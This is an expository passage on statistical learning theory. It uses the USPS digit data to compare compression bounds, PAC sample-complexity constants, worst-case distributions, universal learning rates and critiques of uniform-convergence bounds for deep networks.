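A support vector machine has a further property that the compression bound ignores. If one removes a training example that is not a support vector, the set of support vectors stays the same. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, call a compression scheme with this property *stable*. They proved that if such a scheme keeps at most d examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

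true error < (2 / (l − 2d)) · ( d ln 4 + ln(1/δ) ).

The logarithm of l/d no longer appears in the bound because the examples can be grouped. One can divide the 7,291 digits into 548 piles. The 274 support vectors lie in at most 274 of the piles, so one can pick 274 piles that contain them all. Because the scheme is stable, training on those piles alone gives the same classifier, and the other 274 piles can serve as its test set. The number of ways to choose half of the piles is below 4^274, or about 10^165, which gives the term d ln 4. The older argument had to cover more than 10^505 choices. Only about half of the examples now count as test examples, which is why the bound has a factor of 2 in front.

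For one digit classifier, the new limit is 11.4%, down from 16.9%, if the maximum number of support vectors was set at 274 in advance. Allowing for an unknown number adds less than 0.3 points. The new limit also settled a question that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had left open in 1974. However, the limits for the ten digit classifiers still add up to more than 1, and the improvement doesn't extend to every compression scheme. Floyd and Warmuth showed that the logarithm is unavoidable for some schemes.

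The bound is much smaller if it only has to hold on average over training sets. If we draw 7,292 digits, train on all of them, and then leave one out at random as the new example, only a support vector can cause an error, because leaving out any other digit doesn't change the classifier, and that digit is still classified correctly. The average true error is therefore at most d/(l + 1), where d is the largest number of support vectors that can occur. With d = 274, the bound is 3.8% per classifier.

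Vapnik and Chervonenkis knew this argument in the 1960s, and it involves no union bound. It bounds the average error over training sets, but not how often a particular training set will do much worse. Markov's inequality, the simplest way to get such a guarantee, turns an average of 3.8% into an error bound of 75% that holds with 95% confidence. Even the 3.8% is too high, since many support vectors lie on the correct side of the border and the classifier would still read them correctly if they were left out of training.

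Theorists have also asked whether every class with a finite VC dimension v has a compression scheme that keeps a number of examples depending only on v. Moran and Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that every such class does, with a number exponential in v. An AI system at Google has since proved that a number of order v² log² v is always enough. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents the proof. Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture that a fixed multiple of v is enough is still open.

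The new theorem is a large advance in the theory of compression, but it doesn't help to certify a digit reader. For the weighted-sum rules, v is 257, so v² alone is 66,049, about nine times the number of training digits. A support vector machine over the same rules never needs to keep more than 257 training digits.

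## Constants that are large or never stated

The new compression theorem shows that a scheme can always keep a number of examples of order v² log² v, but it leaves out the constant multiplying that expression, which could be 2 or 2 million. Theorists often leave such constants out, and the ones they do state are often enormous. A bound with a large stated constant still gives an error limit for 7,291 digits, even if the limit is above 100%. If the constant is unstated, the bound gives no limit and only shows how the number of examples grows with the size of the class or the accuracy required.

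### The formula of 1989

Blumer and colleagues, who tied learnability to a finite VC dimension, also worked out how many examples are enough. Take a class of VC dimension v and any learner whose classifier makes no training errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error is at most ε if the number of training examples is at least

max( (4/ε) · log₂(2/δ), (8v/ε) · log₂(13/ε) ).

In the same year, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved a limit in the other direction, which Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, sets beside it. For ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, no learner can give the guarantee with fewer than

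(v − 1) / (32ε)

examples, because some distribution, built for the purpose, would defeat it.

The weighted-sum rules that pick out one digit have a VC dimension of 257. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, about 330,000 examples are enough according to the first formula, and at least 160 are needed according to the second. The number needed for the hardest distribution lies between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about 2,000. With the 7,291 USPS training digits, the first formula gives an error limit of 1.03, which is no limit at all because an error rate can't exceed 1.

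Some of this gap comes from tidying up. The underlying theorem is the ghost-sample inequality from the last section, and solving it for the number of examples n gives

n ≥ (2/ε) · ( v log₂(2en/v) + log₂(2/δ) ).

Because n appears on both sides of this condition, it is awkward to solve by hand, but a computer solves it instantly and gives about 116,000 for the digits. To get a formula they could evaluate by hand, Blumer and colleagues replaced the logarithm of n with a logarithm of 1/ε, which nearly tripled the required n. For 7,291 digits, the original condition gives the 51% limit mentioned earlier, and their formula gives 103%.

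Later papers restate the formula in slightly different ways. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) uses natural logarithms, which brings the requirement to about 229,000 examples. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) adds the two terms instead of taking the larger, and writes "log" without naming a base. The choice between base 2 and base e changes the requirement here by 100,000 examples, though no result in that paper depends on it.

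### Removing a logarithm

The upper formula contains log₂(13/ε) and the lower one does not. For decades, theorists wanted to know which was right.

According to *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025), there are classes and distributions on which a learner that just picks some classifier with no training errors needs a number of examples proportional to (v ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. Avoiding the ln(1/ε) factor in every case therefore requires a different method. Building on an idea of Hans Simon, Hanneke proved that a majority vote of classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data needs only a number of examples proportional to (v + ln(1/δ))/ε. This result matches the lower bound "up to numerical constant factors" and settled a long-standing question.

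The main idea is to bound the probability that two classifiers both misclassify an image. Suppose the first misclassifies a share p of all images, and the second is trained on k new images that were not used to train the first. About pk of these fall in the region where the first is wrong. The second classifies all k correctly, so the 1989 theorem, applied to that region alone, bounds its error there by roughly (v/pk) · log(pk/v). Multiplying by p cancels the p in front, so the probability that both misclassify an image is at most roughly (v/k) · log(pk/v). If p is at most a constant times v/k, the quantity inside the logarithm is at most a constant, and the dependence on ε disappears.

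Hanneke constructed the training sets recursively so that this argument applies at every level of the recursion. On the 7,291 USPS training images, the procedure would train 2,187 classifiers for each digit class and take their majority vote.

The resulting number of examples is

(1800/ε) · ( v + ln(18/δ) ),

which for the digits comes to about 9.5 million, or 29 times the figure from 1989. The proof shows where the 1,800 comes from. When the vote is wrong, a random pair of voters from different branches is jointly wrong at least one time in twelve, which gives a factor of 12. Each pair has only about a quarter of the data as its fresh block, which gives a factor of 4. The 1989 theorem and an allowance for an unlucky block give about 4.1. The last factor, about 9.1, is the logarithm itself, which has stopped growing but has not disappeared. The natural logarithm that Hanneke removed, ln(13/ε),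 is only 5.6 at a 5% error and does not reach 9.1 until the target error is below about 0.15%.

For these rules, the optimal bound requires fewer examples than the 1989 formula only when the target error is below 10^−68. Hanneke called the constants "quite large" and named improving them as the next step for the field. He thought that reducing them by more than about a factor of ten might require a different analysis or even a different algorithm. A tenfold reduction would still leave about 950,000 examples, more than the 1989 formula requires.

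### Simpler learners, larger constants

Most of the later work looked for simpler learners. Kasper Green Larsen proved in 2023 that bagging, a long-established method that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines them by majority vote, is also optimal. In *Majority-of-Three* (2024), Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues studied what may be the simplest candidate, which splits the data into three equal blocks, trains one classifier on each, and takes the majority vote. They proved that it is optimal on average over training sets and conjectured that it is also optimal with high confidence.

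Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in June 2026. A vote of three is wrong only if at least two of the classifiers are wrong on the same image, so it is enough to bound how often two independent classifiers are both wrong. Their theorem has a constant of 10^7, with which the digits would require 52 billion examples. Part of that constant comes from rounding up. The last line of the proof before the rounding has a factor of about 1.5 million, which would require about 8 billion examples.

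The digits may not be realizable, and no weighted-sum rule may separate the 7s from everything else. For that case, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, proved an optimal guarantee in August 2026. If the best classifier in the class has a true error of L*, theirs has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a true error of at most

L* + 2·10^8 · ( √( L*(v + ln(48/δ)) / n ) + (v + ln(48/δ)) / n ).

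If the best rule reads every digit correctly, the bound requires about a trillion examples to guarantee an error of at most 5%. If the best rule misreads 4% of images, the bound requires about 4 × 10^21 examples to guarantee an error within one percentage point of that.

Mathiasen and colleagues write out every constant, which shows how the one in their bound grows. They start with a rule that predicts each example from all the others, and the leading constant in its guarantee is 7,202. Turning that rule into a randomised classifier with a high-confidence guarantee raises the constant to 17,000. They then use a separate set of examples to choose a cut-off, so that the classifier gives the same image the same label every time. This multiplies the constant by about 1,800, to 31 million. Splitting the data three ways brings it to 200 million. The abstract gives 700 million because it replaces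 ln(48/δ) with ln(1/δ) to simplify the formula.

The table gives the number of examples that each result requires for one weighted-sum rule, with ε = 5% and δ = 1%.

| Result | Year | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ehrenfeucht and colleagues: necessary for any learner | 1989 | 160 |
| Blumer and colleagues, before simplification: sufficient | 1989 | 116,000 |
| Blumer and colleagues, simplified: sufficient | 1989 | 330,000 |
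| Hanneke, vote of many classifiers: sufficient | 2015 | 9.5 million |
| Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, vote of three: sufficient | 2026 | 52 billion |
| Mathiasen and colleagues, realizability not assumed, best rule perfect: sufficient | 2026 | 1.1 trillion |

The last three bounds are optimal in the sense that they grow at the same rate as a lower bound. For the vote of three, the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate but differ by a constant factor of 300 million.

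### Bounds without a number

All the bounds in the table at least have a number to complain about. Many others don't. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) restates the 1989 theorem as follows: the learner succeeds if the number of examples is at least

κ₀ · (1/ε) · ( v log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) ), for some universal constant κ₀.

The digits would require about 15,000 examples if κ₀ were 1 and 1.5 million if it were 100. "Universal" means that κ₀ is the same for every class and distribution, but the statement does not give its value.

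The usual O notation omits the constant. In Hanneke's definition, which is common in learning theory, a quantity is O(g) if it is at most some constant times g whenever ε and δ are small enough. The definition does not specify the constant or what counts as "small enough", so a bound stated this way might not apply to an error of 5%. A tilde over the O means that logarithmic factors are also omitted, and these can be large. One earlier agnostic bound, which Mathiasen and colleagues improved on, contains an unstated constant C multiplied by log⁵(n/v). For the digits, log⁵(n/v) is about 420 with natural logarithms. Even if C were 1, this part of the bound would put the error limit at about 15, or 1,500%.

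A current example is *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that every image has one correct label, though no classifier in the class needs to get them all right. It proves that the number of examples needed grows at most roughly as K^(1/3)·v^(2/3)/ε, where K, the diameter of the class, is the largest number of images on which two of its classifiers disagree. For some classes, this rate is tight up to logarithmic factors. For large K, it greatly improves on an earlier upper bound proportional to K.

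Here we can tell without knowing the constant that the bound is useless for the digit images. The rule that always answers "yes" and the rule that always answers "no" are both weighted-sum rules, and they disagree on all 31^256 possible images. The cube root of that number has 128 decimal digits.

### A lower bound for 100 billion pixels

Constants also weaken lower bounds, by being too small. In *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*, Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) studied replicable learners, which, with high probability, produce exactly the same classifier when two research teams run them on separate training sets. The number of examples needed for ordinary learning grows in proportion to v, but they constructed a problem on which a replicable learner needs a number that grows roughly as v^1.5.

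Their theorem requires a VC dimension of at least 10^11 and probabilities of error, failure and disagreement of at most one in 10,000. The weighted-sum rules would reach that dimension on images of 100 billion pixels. The proof then shows that the number of examples must be at least

10^−7 · v^1.5 / (ε ln v).

At v = 10^11, the new bound is 25 times smaller than the 1989 lower bound, which applies to every learner, replicable or not. The new bound exceeds the old one only when v reaches about 10^14.

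These numbers come from the proof and do not reflect any real threshold. The condition on v is there because one step requires √v / ln v to be larger than 10,800. The 10^−7 is a product of several small factors that comes to almost 6 × 10^−7 before the last rounding. Replicable learning may well be harder at v = 257 too, but the theorem does not cover that case. It does establish the exponent, and 1.5 is the right one for this problem because Larsen and colleagues also found a learner that succeeds with nearly as few examples.

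### Why theorists accept this

One reason is that loose constants make shorter proofs. Each step of a proof can use a simple, slightly loose inequality or a tighter one that takes half a page. The looseness multiplies from step to step, as it did in the agnostic theorem, but the reader can follow the argument. The main appeal of *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* is its short proof. Rawal had found a longer one, and he and Zhivotovskiy used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 Pro to help search for a simpler argument. They worked on shortening the proof and left the constant at 10^7.

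Another reason is that most theorists study rates. They want to know whether the number of examples grows with v or with v^1.5, and whether a logarithmic factor is necessary or an artifact of the proof. Constants don't affect the answers. *Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter of course notes from Princeton, describes its standard formula as the rough format of a typical bound, "not an actual bound", and acknowledges being "a bit sloppy with constants". This does little harm there, because the chapter relies on held-out data to measure a trained network's error.

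The sloppiness can still decide whether a bound is vacuous. The notes prove that for N possible classifiers and m examples, the gap between true error and training error is at most

2 · √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

The proof, which uses Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, gives √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ), which is 2.8 times smaller than the printed formula. For a weighted-sum rule with 8-bit weights and the 7,291 digits, the printed formula allows a gap of 89%, worse than tossing a coin, while the formula from the proof allows 31%.

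Ignoring constants has helped theorists show that voting removes a logarithmic factor that some single classifiers cannot avoid, and that three voters are enough. But the theorems give little help in choosing a method for a particular data set. Each voter in a majority of three is trained on only 2,430 of the 7,291 digits. The theorem guarantees that, for small enough errors, the vote has a better worst case than the worst learner that fits the training data, but it doesn't show whether three classifiers trained on a third of the digits each would beat one trained on all of them.

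### What perfect constants would achieve

Tightening PAC bounds may not be enough to make them useful. We can partly test this in a setting where theorists know the best constant.

That setting is realizable learning, with a guarantee that holds on average over training sets. The one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth lists every way the class can label the n training images and the new one. It draws a line between any two labellings that differ on exactly one image, and gives each line a direction. Once the labels of the training images are known, at most two labellings remain possible. If there are two, a line joins them, and the algorithm predicts the new image's label from the labelling the line points to.

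Now leave out each of the n + 1 images in turn. The algorithm misreads an image only if the corresponding line points away from the correct labelling, so the number of mistakes is the number of lines leaving it. Haussler and colleagues proved that any collection of these labellings has at most v times as many lines as labellings. It follows that one can choose the directions so that no more than v lines leave any labelling. The algorithm therefore makes at most v mistakes in n + 1 attempts, and its average error is at most

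v / (n + 1).

For one weighted-sum rule on the USPS digits, the bound on average error is 257/7,292, or 3.5%. Guaranteeing an average error of 5% would require about 5,100 examples, not 330,000. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) notes that the bound's constant factor of 1 is tight in the limit of large samples, so no other learner can guarantee a much lower average error for every distribution.

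The difference between 51% and 3.5% suggests that for small classes, constants and logarithms account for most of the looseness. But the 3.5% limit requires a perfect rule in the class and holds only on average. At 95% confidence, Markov's inequality raises it to 70%, and Mathiasen and colleagues point out that some versions of the algorithm do no better than Markov's inequality suggests. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) reaches the optimal rate with high confidence by combining predictions based on growing portions of the training data, but it does not keep the sharp constant. The algorithm is also impractical in this form, since its graph for the digits could have up to 10^485 labellings. And the limits for ten one-digit rules would still add up to 35%, while the measured error of the support vector machine was 4.04%.

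Better constants would not make a VC bound useful for that support vector machine. Its VC dimension is about 2.8 million, and the 1989 lower bound, even with its small constant of 1/32, shows that no learner can guarantee an error of at most 12.5% for every distribution, at 99% confidence, with fewer than about 700,000 examples. That is nearly a hundred times the size of the USPS training set. Any bound that depends only on the VC dimension and the number of examples must therefore be useless here, and similar proofs exist for large neural networks. The machine still does well because the USPS data is much easier to learn than the distribution behind the lower bound.

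## The cost of covering every possible distribution

The 1989 lower bound in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, comes from a distribution designed to be hard for every learner. The construction works for any class with a VC dimension of at least 2. For the rules that weigh 256 pixels, it produces a stream of mail in which most images are blank and the rest contain a single dot in one of the 256 pixel positions. Before the mail starts, a coin toss for each position decides whether a dot there counts as a 7. Blank images always count as 7s.

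The problem is realizable because each position has its own weight, so some weighted-sum rule agrees with all the coin tosses. But a learner can find out a dot's label only by seeing a dot in the same position.

### Dots instead of digits

For a target error of 5%, 60% of the images are blank and the other 40% each contain a dot, so each position appears about once in 640 images. The lower bound's 160 examples contain about 64 dots, which cover about 57 different positions. A learner can only guess on the other 199 and gets half of them wrong, for an error of about 16%.

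The proof also allows for much luckier samples. A learner that has seen half of the positions still has to guess on the other half, which make up 20% of the mail, so its error averages at least 10%. Because the error can't exceed 40%, the share of dots, it must be above 5% with a probability of more than one in seven. A sample of this size misses at least half of the positions often enough to keep the overall chance of failure above 1%. That chance is an average over the coin tosses, so for at least one set of labels the chance of failure is at least as high.

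Ehrenfeucht and colleagues did not try hard to find the best constant. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved it by a factor of 8/3, which raises the minimum number of examples for these rules from 160 to about 427.

With 7,291 examples, the hardest stream of this kind has dots on 3.5% of the images, so each position appears once on average. About 37% of the positions are then missing from the sample, and guessing on them gives an average error of 0.65%. The one-inclusion graph algorithm guarantees an average error of at most 3.5% on every distribution, which is about five times the error any learner must make on this stream.

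The support vector machine that reads the digits best does much worse on its hardest distribution, because its VC dimension is about 2.8 million. That distribution has 2.8 million equally common images, with labels set by coin tosses. The 7,291 training examples include only about a quarter of one percent of these images, so the machine's error on a yes-or-no question stays at about 49.9%.

Real mail is easier because the labels of different images are related. Two images that look alike almost always represent the same digit, and the nearest-neighbour rule, which relies only on this similarity, has an error rate of 4.29% on the USPS digits. The same rule would be right half the time on a dot in a new position, because the dot's label is unrelated to the others. The VC dimension and the size of the training set don't distinguish between these two kinds of mail.

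### Early complaints

The objection that PAC bounds are based on the worst case is almost as old as the bounds. In 1989, Buntine argued in *A Critique of the Valiant Model* that the model could give overly cautious estimates because it used a worst-case analysis and ignored what was in the sample.

Buntine's example was a steel plant that uses six yes-or-no attributes to decide whether to anneal (heat-treat) each product. There are 64 possible products and 2^64 possible rules. With 200 examples and 90% confidence, the union bound limits the error to 23%. But 200 examples would usually include most of the 64 products, and the few missing ones would probably be rare. If four were missing, he put the error at around 4/64, or 6%. If the sample consisted of the same product 200 times, the estimate ought to be much higher, but the union bound would still be 23%.

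The worst distribution explains only part of that 23%. If all 64 products were equally common, a sample of 200 would miss products that make up about 4% of output, on average. The least favourable mix, built like the stream of dots, would raise this to about 12%, so a perfect worst-case analysis could at best halve the limit. Lowering it to 6% would require looking at the sample or knowing something about the mix.

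Buntine's second objection was that a bound covering every classifier with a perfect training score also covers the worst of them, which a sensible learning method is unlikely to choose. Similarly, if at most three of the 200 apples in a carton are bad, the worst pick could be a bad apple, but a random pick has at least a 98.5% chance of being good.

Buntine proposed a Bayesian estimate instead. It starts from a *prior*, a set of beliefs, held before seeing any examples, about which mixes of products are likely. In 24 simulated samples, this estimate was usually just above the largest error that a consistent classifier could have, and occasionally fell below it. But Buntine drew the simulated mixes from the same prior that the estimate used, so these results give no assurance for a plant with an unusual mix.

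*Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) lists the pessimistic assumptions behind VC bounds: the labels follow the hardest rule in the class, the inputs come from the hardest distribution, and the learner picks the worst classifier that fits the data. The paper analyses a learner that picks a consistent classifier at random, with probability proportional to its prior, and bounds its error by the information that each new label provides. This gives realistic learning curves if the prior is right. If the prior is unknown, replacing it with worst-case quantities gives VC bounds again.

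### Learning curves of small networks

In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro tested whether typical data really are easier, using simple, controlled tasks. In one task, a network had to tell whether more than half of 50 switches were on. In another, it had to tell whether 50 numbers between 0 and 1 added up to more than 25. Both tasks used networks with 50 inputs and no intermediate layer, so the VC dimension was the same. For each training set size from 40 to 500, they trained 20 networks and tested each on 2,048 new examples.

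The error on the switches fell exponentially with the number of examples m, much faster than the 1/m rate in the VC bound. The error on the real numbers fell as 1/m, and that curve fit the results with an r² of 0.996, compared with 0.943 for the exponential, where 1 is a perfect fit. Two harder tasks, with three intermediate units and up to 1,000 examples, showed the same pattern, though Cohn and Tesauro were less sure of the exponential curve there.

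All the measured errors were below the theoretical bounds, but on the real-number tasks they were within a small constant factor of the average-error bound of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. Changing the inputs from binary to real numbers was enough to bring the error close to the worst case, even though the inputs were random and not designed to be hard. Cohn and Tesauro concluded that worst-case bounds might be more relevant to ordinary performance than people had realised.

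Physicists had predicted that error would fall exponentially on problems with a "gap", where no possible network has a very small but nonzero error, because training examples would quickly rule out every imperfect network. *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (Cohn and Tesauro, 1992) reported no evidence of such a gap in the cases where error fell exponentially, so this explanation remained unconfirmed.

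### One distribution at a time

In any fixed stream, every position eventually turns up, and the error falls exponentially as the sample grows. For a stream to be hard at a larger sample size, its dots must be rarer. The table gives the average error of the best possible learner on three streams of dots, each tuned to be hardest at one sample size.

| Training examples | Stream tuned to 1,000 | Stream tuned to 7,291 | Stream tuned to 50,000 |
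|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| 7,291 | 0.009% | 0.65% | 0.22% |
| 50,000 | almost 0 | 0.002% | 0.09% |

The error in every column falls exponentially as n grows. But a guarantee for all distributions has to cover the highest error in each row, and those errors (4.7%, 0.65% and 0.09%) fall only in proportion to 1/n.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, made this observation the basis of a theory. They point out that in practice the source of the data stays the same while the learner collects more of it, so what people observe is one column, not the row-by-row maximum. In their definition, a class is *universally learnable* at a rate R if some learner has the following property. For every realizable distribution there are constants C and c, both above zero, such that

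average true error after n examples ≤ C · R(c·n) for all n.

In PAC learning, one pair of constants has to serve for all distributions. Here each distribution has its own.

"A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that, apart from trivial classes with one or two members, only three outcomes are possible. The best rate is exponential, or it is 1/n, or the error goes to zero with no guaranteed rate. The rules that count inked pixels illustrate the first two. If ink comes in whole pixels, the union bound over the 258 cut-offs limits the chance that any imperfect one classifies all n examples correctly to 258 · (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the smallest error of an imperfect cut-off. This bound shrinks exponentially as n grows. If a scanner measures ink on a continuous scale, there are always cut-offs closer to the right one, and for every learner there is some distribution on which the error shrinks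 no faster than 1/n.

These cases differ in how long an opponent can keep asking a certain kind of question. Each question names an amount of ink, and each of the two possible labels must be consistent with some cut-off that also agrees with all the earlier answers. With 258 cut-offs, the opponent runs out of such questions after eight. On a continuous scale, the opponent can keep halving the remaining interval forever. The best rate is exponential exactly when the opponent cannot go on forever.

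The theory explains how errors can fall much faster than the PAC rate, but it doesn't bound the error for a given data set, because C and c depend on the unknown distribution. There are finitely many 16 × 16 images in 31 shades of grey, so every class of rules for them is finite and learnable at an exponential rate. For the weighted-sum rules with 8-bit weights, the argument above gives a bound below 1 only when n exceeds about 1,425/ε, which is more than 14 million examples if the best imperfect rule misreads one image in 10,000. Theorists are still working out how the two approaches fit together. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) studies whether a universal rate and a uniform, PAC-style rate are compatible when the learner predicts a number and a perfect rule may not exist.

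Exponential curves are also rare on real data. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) notes that they appear in machine learning only under strong assumptions, such as a clear margin between the classes. With K equally common items to learn, the error falls as e^(−n/K), but when a few items are common and many others are rare, it falls as a power law, n^(−β). *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) studies a similar toy model and reports that β is well below 1 in most experiments, so the error falls more slowly than 1/n. The error on typical data therefore seems to be below the worst case mainly because it starts low, and much less because it falls fast.

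### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image-classification networks on photographs whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks still learned to reproduce every random label in the training set. With ten equally likely labels, no classifier can have a true error below 90% on new images that are also labeled at random. When the same networks trained on the true labels, they again fitted the training images perfectly, but they also classified most new images correctly.

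A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the number of examples and the training error has the same value in both runs. It must be at least 90% to be valid for the random labels, so it is at least 90% for the true labels too. A more careful proof or smaller constants can't change this.

The result was consistent with VC theory, which already implied that a class able to fit any labels on the training images has no useful bound. It showed that ordinary training could reach this capacity in practice. But the argument concerns a class fixed in advance, as Bartlett and Long (2021) point out in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*. A bound may instead depend on a property of the trained network, such as the size of its weights, that might be small after training on true labels and large after training on random ones.

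### When the bound grows with the data

Several groups proved bounds of this type. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how these bounds changed as the number of training examples, m, grew. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST until the networks classified 99% of the training digits correctly by a comfortable margin. The test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), so doubling the data cut it by about a quarter. The bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68, so doubling the data raised them by at least about 60%. They rose because they increase with the distance between the network's weights and their starting values, and that distance grew with the number of training examples.

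The bounds got worse with more training data when the network updated its weights after every example, and behaved better with larger batches. Still, a bound that gets worse with more data is hard to accept as an explanation of why the network works, and Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the proof method the bounds shared was at fault.

*Uniform convergence* is a method of bounding true error by showing that, on nearly every training set, the training error and the true error are close for all the classifiers in some set at once. To get the tightest bound the method allows, Nagarajan and Kolter shrank the set to the classifiers that the learner actually produces. They then constructed a problem in which all of these classifiers have a tiny true error, but the method still cannot give a useful bound.

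Each input in the problem has a few informative coordinates, which are the same for every example with the same label, and a very large number D of coordinates filled with random noise. The learner is a linear classifier whose weights start at zero. It takes one training step, so its weights become the sum of the m training inputs, with the sign of each input set by its label. On a new example, the informative coordinates add 4 to the score for the correct label, and the noise coordinates add a random amount with a standard deviation of 32·√(m/D). If D is a thousand times m, this standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

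On a training example, the weights contain a copy of that example's own noise, which adds another 32 to the score. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the score to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. But noise with its sign reversed is just as likely as the original, so the learner could equally well have drawn the altered training set. A uniform convergence bound can ignore a share δ of unlucky training sets, but it must ignore the same ones for all classifiers, and each classifier has its own bad training set. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that for δ up to 1/4 and D large enough, the true error is at most ε while the best two-sided bound is at least 1 − ε.

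They found the same effect in a trained network. The data were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere a point came from. Its accuracy on new points kept improving as the training set grew to about 65,000 examples. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all of them wrong. The boundary it had learned was right almost everywhere but bulged around each training point.

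### Replies

The proof covers *two-sided* bounds, which limit the gap between training error and true error in both directions. Bartlett and Long object that a guarantee only has to rule out a bad classifier doing well on the training data, while the example shows a good classifier doing badly on an unlucky sample. Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated part of this objection. They showed that the problem also affects common PAC-Bayes bounds, even though theorists state them in one direction, and said they knew of no easy way to make the existing tools truly one-sided.

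*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) gave a different reply. It applied uniform convergence to a stand-in for the trained classifier and then bounded the difference in error between the two. In the example above, the natural stand-in is the same rule with its noise weights set to zero, which has few parameters and a tight bound. Nagarajan and Kolter knew about this rule but argued that no uniform convergence bound for it could extend to the original classifier. Negrea and colleagues showed that a separate argument could link the two classifiers' errors, both for a problem of this kind and for a regression problem. Their method makes uniform convergence useful as one step in an explanation, but it doesn't let someone calculate a bound from a data set and a trained network alone, because finding a good stand-in requires knowing a lot about the distribution.

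### Memorised noise that may or may not do harm

Bartlett and Long looked beyond uniform convergence to find out which tools could certify that a classifier is good. They studied linear regression, in which the learner predicts a number, and a method that fits every training point exactly with the smallest possible weights. The method memorises the random noise in the training values, yet in some problems its predictions are nearly as good as possible.

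Their theorem covers any formula that computes an error bound from the learned predictor, the number of examples n and δ, provided that the bound is valid for a broad family of distributions and that doubling n raises it by at most a constant factor. For every such formula, there are well-behaved problems, with inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, in which the predictor's excess error shrinks as 1/√n. But for most sample sizes, the formula gives a bound above some fixed constant at least half the time.

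The proof compares two sources of data. The first produces fresh inputs that never repeat, so the noise a predictor memorises in training does almost no harm. The second picks every example at random from a list of 2n inputs drawn in advance. A training set from this source contains about half the list, so the predictor will often meet inputs whose noise it has memorised, and it will do badly on them. Bartlett and Long adjusted the noise so that both sources lead to exactly the same distribution of predictors. An error bound that depends only on the predictor therefore can't distinguish the sources and has to be large for both.

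The theorem's construction uses a different distribution for each sample size, and Bartlett and Long didn't know whether that was necessary. The proof doesn't cover formulas that also use the training inputs, since these might take repeated inputs into account. Earlier theorems give tight limits for this method, but they require facts about the distribution of the inputs.

### Would better constants help?

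Neither theorem settles whether existing bounds for large networks are vacuous only because their proofs are too loose. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to Be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question. It calls a bound *uniformly tight* if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution, and proves that no bound calculated from the training set, the trained classifier and the hypothesis class can be uniformly tight when the VC dimension d is at least twice the number of examples n.

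Suppose the class can label d equally common inputs in every possible way, and coin tosses decide the labels. A classifier that fits all n training examples may come from an algorithm that always favours this classifier, which happens to be the right one, so its true error is 0. Or it may come from an algorithm that picked at random among all the classifiers that fit, and so be wrong on about half the inputs not in the training set. The training set and the classifier look the same in both cases. An estimate halfway between the two errors is off by about (d − n)/4d in each case, and any other estimate is further off in one of them.

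When n is half of d, the true error is either 0 or about 25%, and the estimate is off by at least 12.5 percentage points in about half of the cases. For the support vector machine on the digits, the true error is either 0 or about 50%, and the unavoidable error in the estimate is about 25 points. The theorem doesn't apply to the weighted-sum rules, because the number of digits is far larger than the rules' VC dimension. It also doesn't apply to held-out data, since the random pick could nearly always be detected with twenty held-out images.

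Gastpar and colleagues proved a trade-off for bounds that take the learning algorithm into account. If an algorithm learns some part of a rich class well, no bound for that algorithm can be tight for all distributions. Suppose each example is a row of switches, and its label records whether an odd number of the switches in an unknown subset are on. With fewer examples than switches, many rules fit the training data, and a learner can succeed only by favouring some of them. If the right rule is among those it favours, it makes no errors. If not, it may still find a favoured rule that fits the training data but is wrong on half of all new examples. For rules of this general type with 11 possible labels instead of two, any estimate of the error is off by at least 45 percentage points at least 40% of the time.

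Such puzzles are very different from photographs or handwriting, although some networks can learn them. Gastpar and colleagues accept that other researchers may interpret the theorems differently. A bound that is not uniformly tight can still be tight for one algorithm on one data set, which is all a user needs. But their results show that, for large networks, improving the constants cannot make a bound of this kind accurate for every algorithm and distribution.

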